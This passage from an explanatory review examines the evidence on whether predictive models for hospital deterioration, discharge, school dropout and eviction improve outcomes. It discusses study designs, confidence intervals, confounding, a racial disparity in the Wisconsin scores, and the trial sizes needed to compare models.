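Another design groups patients by how staff respond to an alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients with high-risk alerts. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of this group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the others (about 31). The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.88.

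But staff chose whom to reassess, and their reasons could be related to patients' chances of survival. Some patients' hearts might also have stopped so soon after the alert that staff had no time to respond. The confidence interval is wide, and it covers only chance variation, so the true uncertainty is greater than it shows.

### Discharge predictions in Connecticut

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that predicts each morning which patients will be ready to leave within 24 or 48 hours. Staff can use these predictions to arrange care at home or a place in another facility. At all seven hospitals in the network, the models ranked patients by likelihood of discharge more accurately than doctors' expected discharge dates did. For discharge within 48 hours, the models' areas under the ROC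 curve were 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the doctors' dates.

The researchers estimated the effect on length of stay by comparing 15 hospital units that had fully adopted the tool with 12 that had not. They used data from mid-January to mid-April of each year.

| Average stay in days | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| Comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

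Between 2021 and 2023, stays lengthened by 0.22 days in the units that adopted the tool and by 0.89 days in the comparison units. The difference of 0.67 days is the estimated reduction from the tool, assuming stays in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

That assumption is hard to check. Stays rose by similar amounts in the two groups from 2021 to 2022, but five adopting units were already piloting the tool by then. The hospitals did not choose the units at random. If something else made stays longer in the comparison units in 2023, the estimate would include that increase as a benefit of the tool. Starting from 2022 instead of 2021 lowers the estimate to 0.57 days. A before-and-after comparison from 2022 gives 0.12 days.

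Na and colleagues give 0.67 without a range, and with only 27 units, the margin of error could be large. If changes in the average stay normally varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.8 days, the 95% margin would be about 0.6 days. The researchers warn that a few very long stays could affect the averages. Some doctors in the comparison units also used the predictions, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

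The adopting units treat 49,424 patients a year, so a reduction of 0.67 days per patient would free about 33,000 patient-days. The researchers value this at $55 million if the beds stay empty and $72 million if new patients fill them. Each tenth of a day in the estimated reduction therefore changes the projection by $8 million to $11 million a year.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk label for each student in the years before high school. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 students whose graduation outcomes were known. The system's area under the ROC curve was 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

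These figures don't show whether the labels helped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence their own outcomes, uses graduation warnings as an example. Schools want a high-risk prediction to turn out wrong, because they hope to help the student graduate.

The system assigns risk labels using score cut-offs. Students just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, but schools give priority to those with the higher-risk label. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

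| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harm. The system covers the whole state, but few students score close enough to a cut-off to be useful for this comparison. Reducing the margin of error for the high-risk label from 6.8 points to 2 would take about 22,000 such students. The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off, and the effect on those with the lowest scores, who are the most likely to drop out, could be larger or smaller.

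Schools' responses may explain part of the uncertainty. The state recommended helping high-risk students first but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. A weak result could therefore mean that schools did little or that their efforts failed.

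The scores also differed by race among students who were equally likely to graduate, a flaw that the overall accuracy does not show. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.60. Lower scores mean higher predicted risk, so a school that worked through the list in order would help the White students first.

In Wisconsin, information about schools and districts predicts dropout almost as well as the full model, and one tenth of dropouts come from five schools. Perdomo and colleagues therefore argue that the simpler approach of directing help to students in the schools with the worst prospects would raise graduation by at least as much as using the full model, if help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. They caution against applying this result to places with a different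 social geography, such as New York City.

Earlier randomised trials of school warning systems were also disappointing. In a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Eviction prevention in St. Louis

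Studies of eviction outreach provide good evidence about whom to visit but little about what the visits achieve. In *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) found that simulated caseworkers guided by risk scores reached more eviction-prone properties in the same time than those who visited whole neighbourhoods or buildings with recent evictions.

*Who Pays the RENT?* uses court records from St. Louis and its surrounding county to estimate how many evictions could be prevented by visiting properties that a model classes as high-risk. In the county, 24.7% of these properties had an eviction filing in the following three months, compared with 0.5% of the others. The researchers compared targeting high-risk properties with visiting whole neighbourhoods, giving each policy enough resources to visit every property in three neighbourhoods. If a visit cuts the chance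 of eviction by 30%, as they assumed, targeting would prevent 67 evictions in the county and visiting whole neighbourhoods would prevent 12.

The 30% is an assumption, so these numbers are not field results. If visits reduced evictions by only 10%, the totals would be about 22 and 4. Targeting would still be better by the same ratio if visits worked equally well everywhere. The advantage would shrink if visits helped the tenants at highest risk less. It would disappear if visits cut evictions by only about 5% at the targeted properties but by 30% under the neighbourhood policy.

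A pilot by two of the same researchers will provide some of the missing evidence. J-PAL's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Eviction Prevention for Low-Income Tenants* describes a plan to survey 1,111 at-risk households. The survey will show how well the model predicts evictions, including informal ones that never reach court, and what support tenants say they need. The researchers will again use simulations to evaluate the outreach itself.

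### Randomised trials of hospital warnings

The strongest evidence that a hospital warning model can save lives comes from a trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System, published in 2025. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Patients in units with the system also had shorter stays.

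If the two groups were equal in size and patients' outcomes were independent, the 0.40 percentage point difference would have a margin of error of about 0.14 points. The true margin is probably wider because patients in the same unit share staff and routines.

CONCERN computes its score from the records nurses make while monitoring patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the score makes nurses' expert judgement visible to the whole care team. Nurses in the comparison units made judgements too, so much of the benefit may have come from sharing what nurses already suspected. A hospital where doctors and nurses communicate better might gain less from the same model.

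Other studies found changes in care but no clear fall in deaths. Clinical Trials Arena describes a randomised trial in which an AI tool gave doctors feedback on their treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Compliance with the treatment guideline was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but the feedback had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The trial had only 301 patients. If about 15% of them died, the margin of error for the difference in death rates would be about 8 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

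*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a non-randomised study, found that fewer patients needed a higher level of care after a hospital introduced a warning model, but deaths did not fall. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who summarised the study, notes that it tested the model together with a new way for nurses and doctors to work together. A hospital that installed only the model might not get the same result.

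Trials can separate these effects by giving both groups the same procedures and hiding the predictions from one of them. SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts in five hospitals, used a version of this design. According to Critical Care Reviews, wards switched from hidden to visible alerts at staggered, randomly chosen times. Because the system also generates alerts for the wards that can't see them, researchers can compare patients whose alerts were hidden with similar patients whose doctors saw the alerts.

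Randomising within a ward is more difficult. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) randomised groups of beds on a heart ward to either a display of patients' changing risk or usual care. The same staff could look after both groups, so if they learned from the display to recognise warning signs in patients without it, the trial would underestimate the display's effect.

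### One trial gives one point on the value curve

A trial that compares a model with usual care measures the value of a prediction at one level of quality. It doesn't show whether a better model would add much or whether a simpler one would do almost as well. Usual care also includes clinicians' own predictions, so the trial compares the model with predictions of some quality rather than with no prediction.

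Comparing two models usually takes a much larger trial than comparing one model with none, because the difference in outcomes tends to be smaller. A trial would need about 15,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55%. If a better model lowered the rate further, to 0.45%, detecting that improvement would take about 156,000 patients. Both numbers would be higher if the trial randomised whole units instead of individual patients.

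A hospital could measure more points on the curve by deliberately making some predictions less accurate, as simulations do with synthetic predictors. But withholding the best available warnings from patients would be hard to justify once a trial had shown that they save lives. Comparing an old model with its replacement is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the new one is better. To estimate the prediction-access ratio, a trial would also have to vary how many patients staff can help.

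Researchers can instead use a trial to improve a simulation. The readmission study assumed that a clinician would prevent 10% of readmissions among the patients seen. A trial could measure that percentage and how often clinicians follow the ranking. Researchers could then use both measurements in the simulation to estimate the value of better models. They would still have to assume how well treatment works for patients whom only a better model would flag, because the model in the trial would not have flagged any of them.
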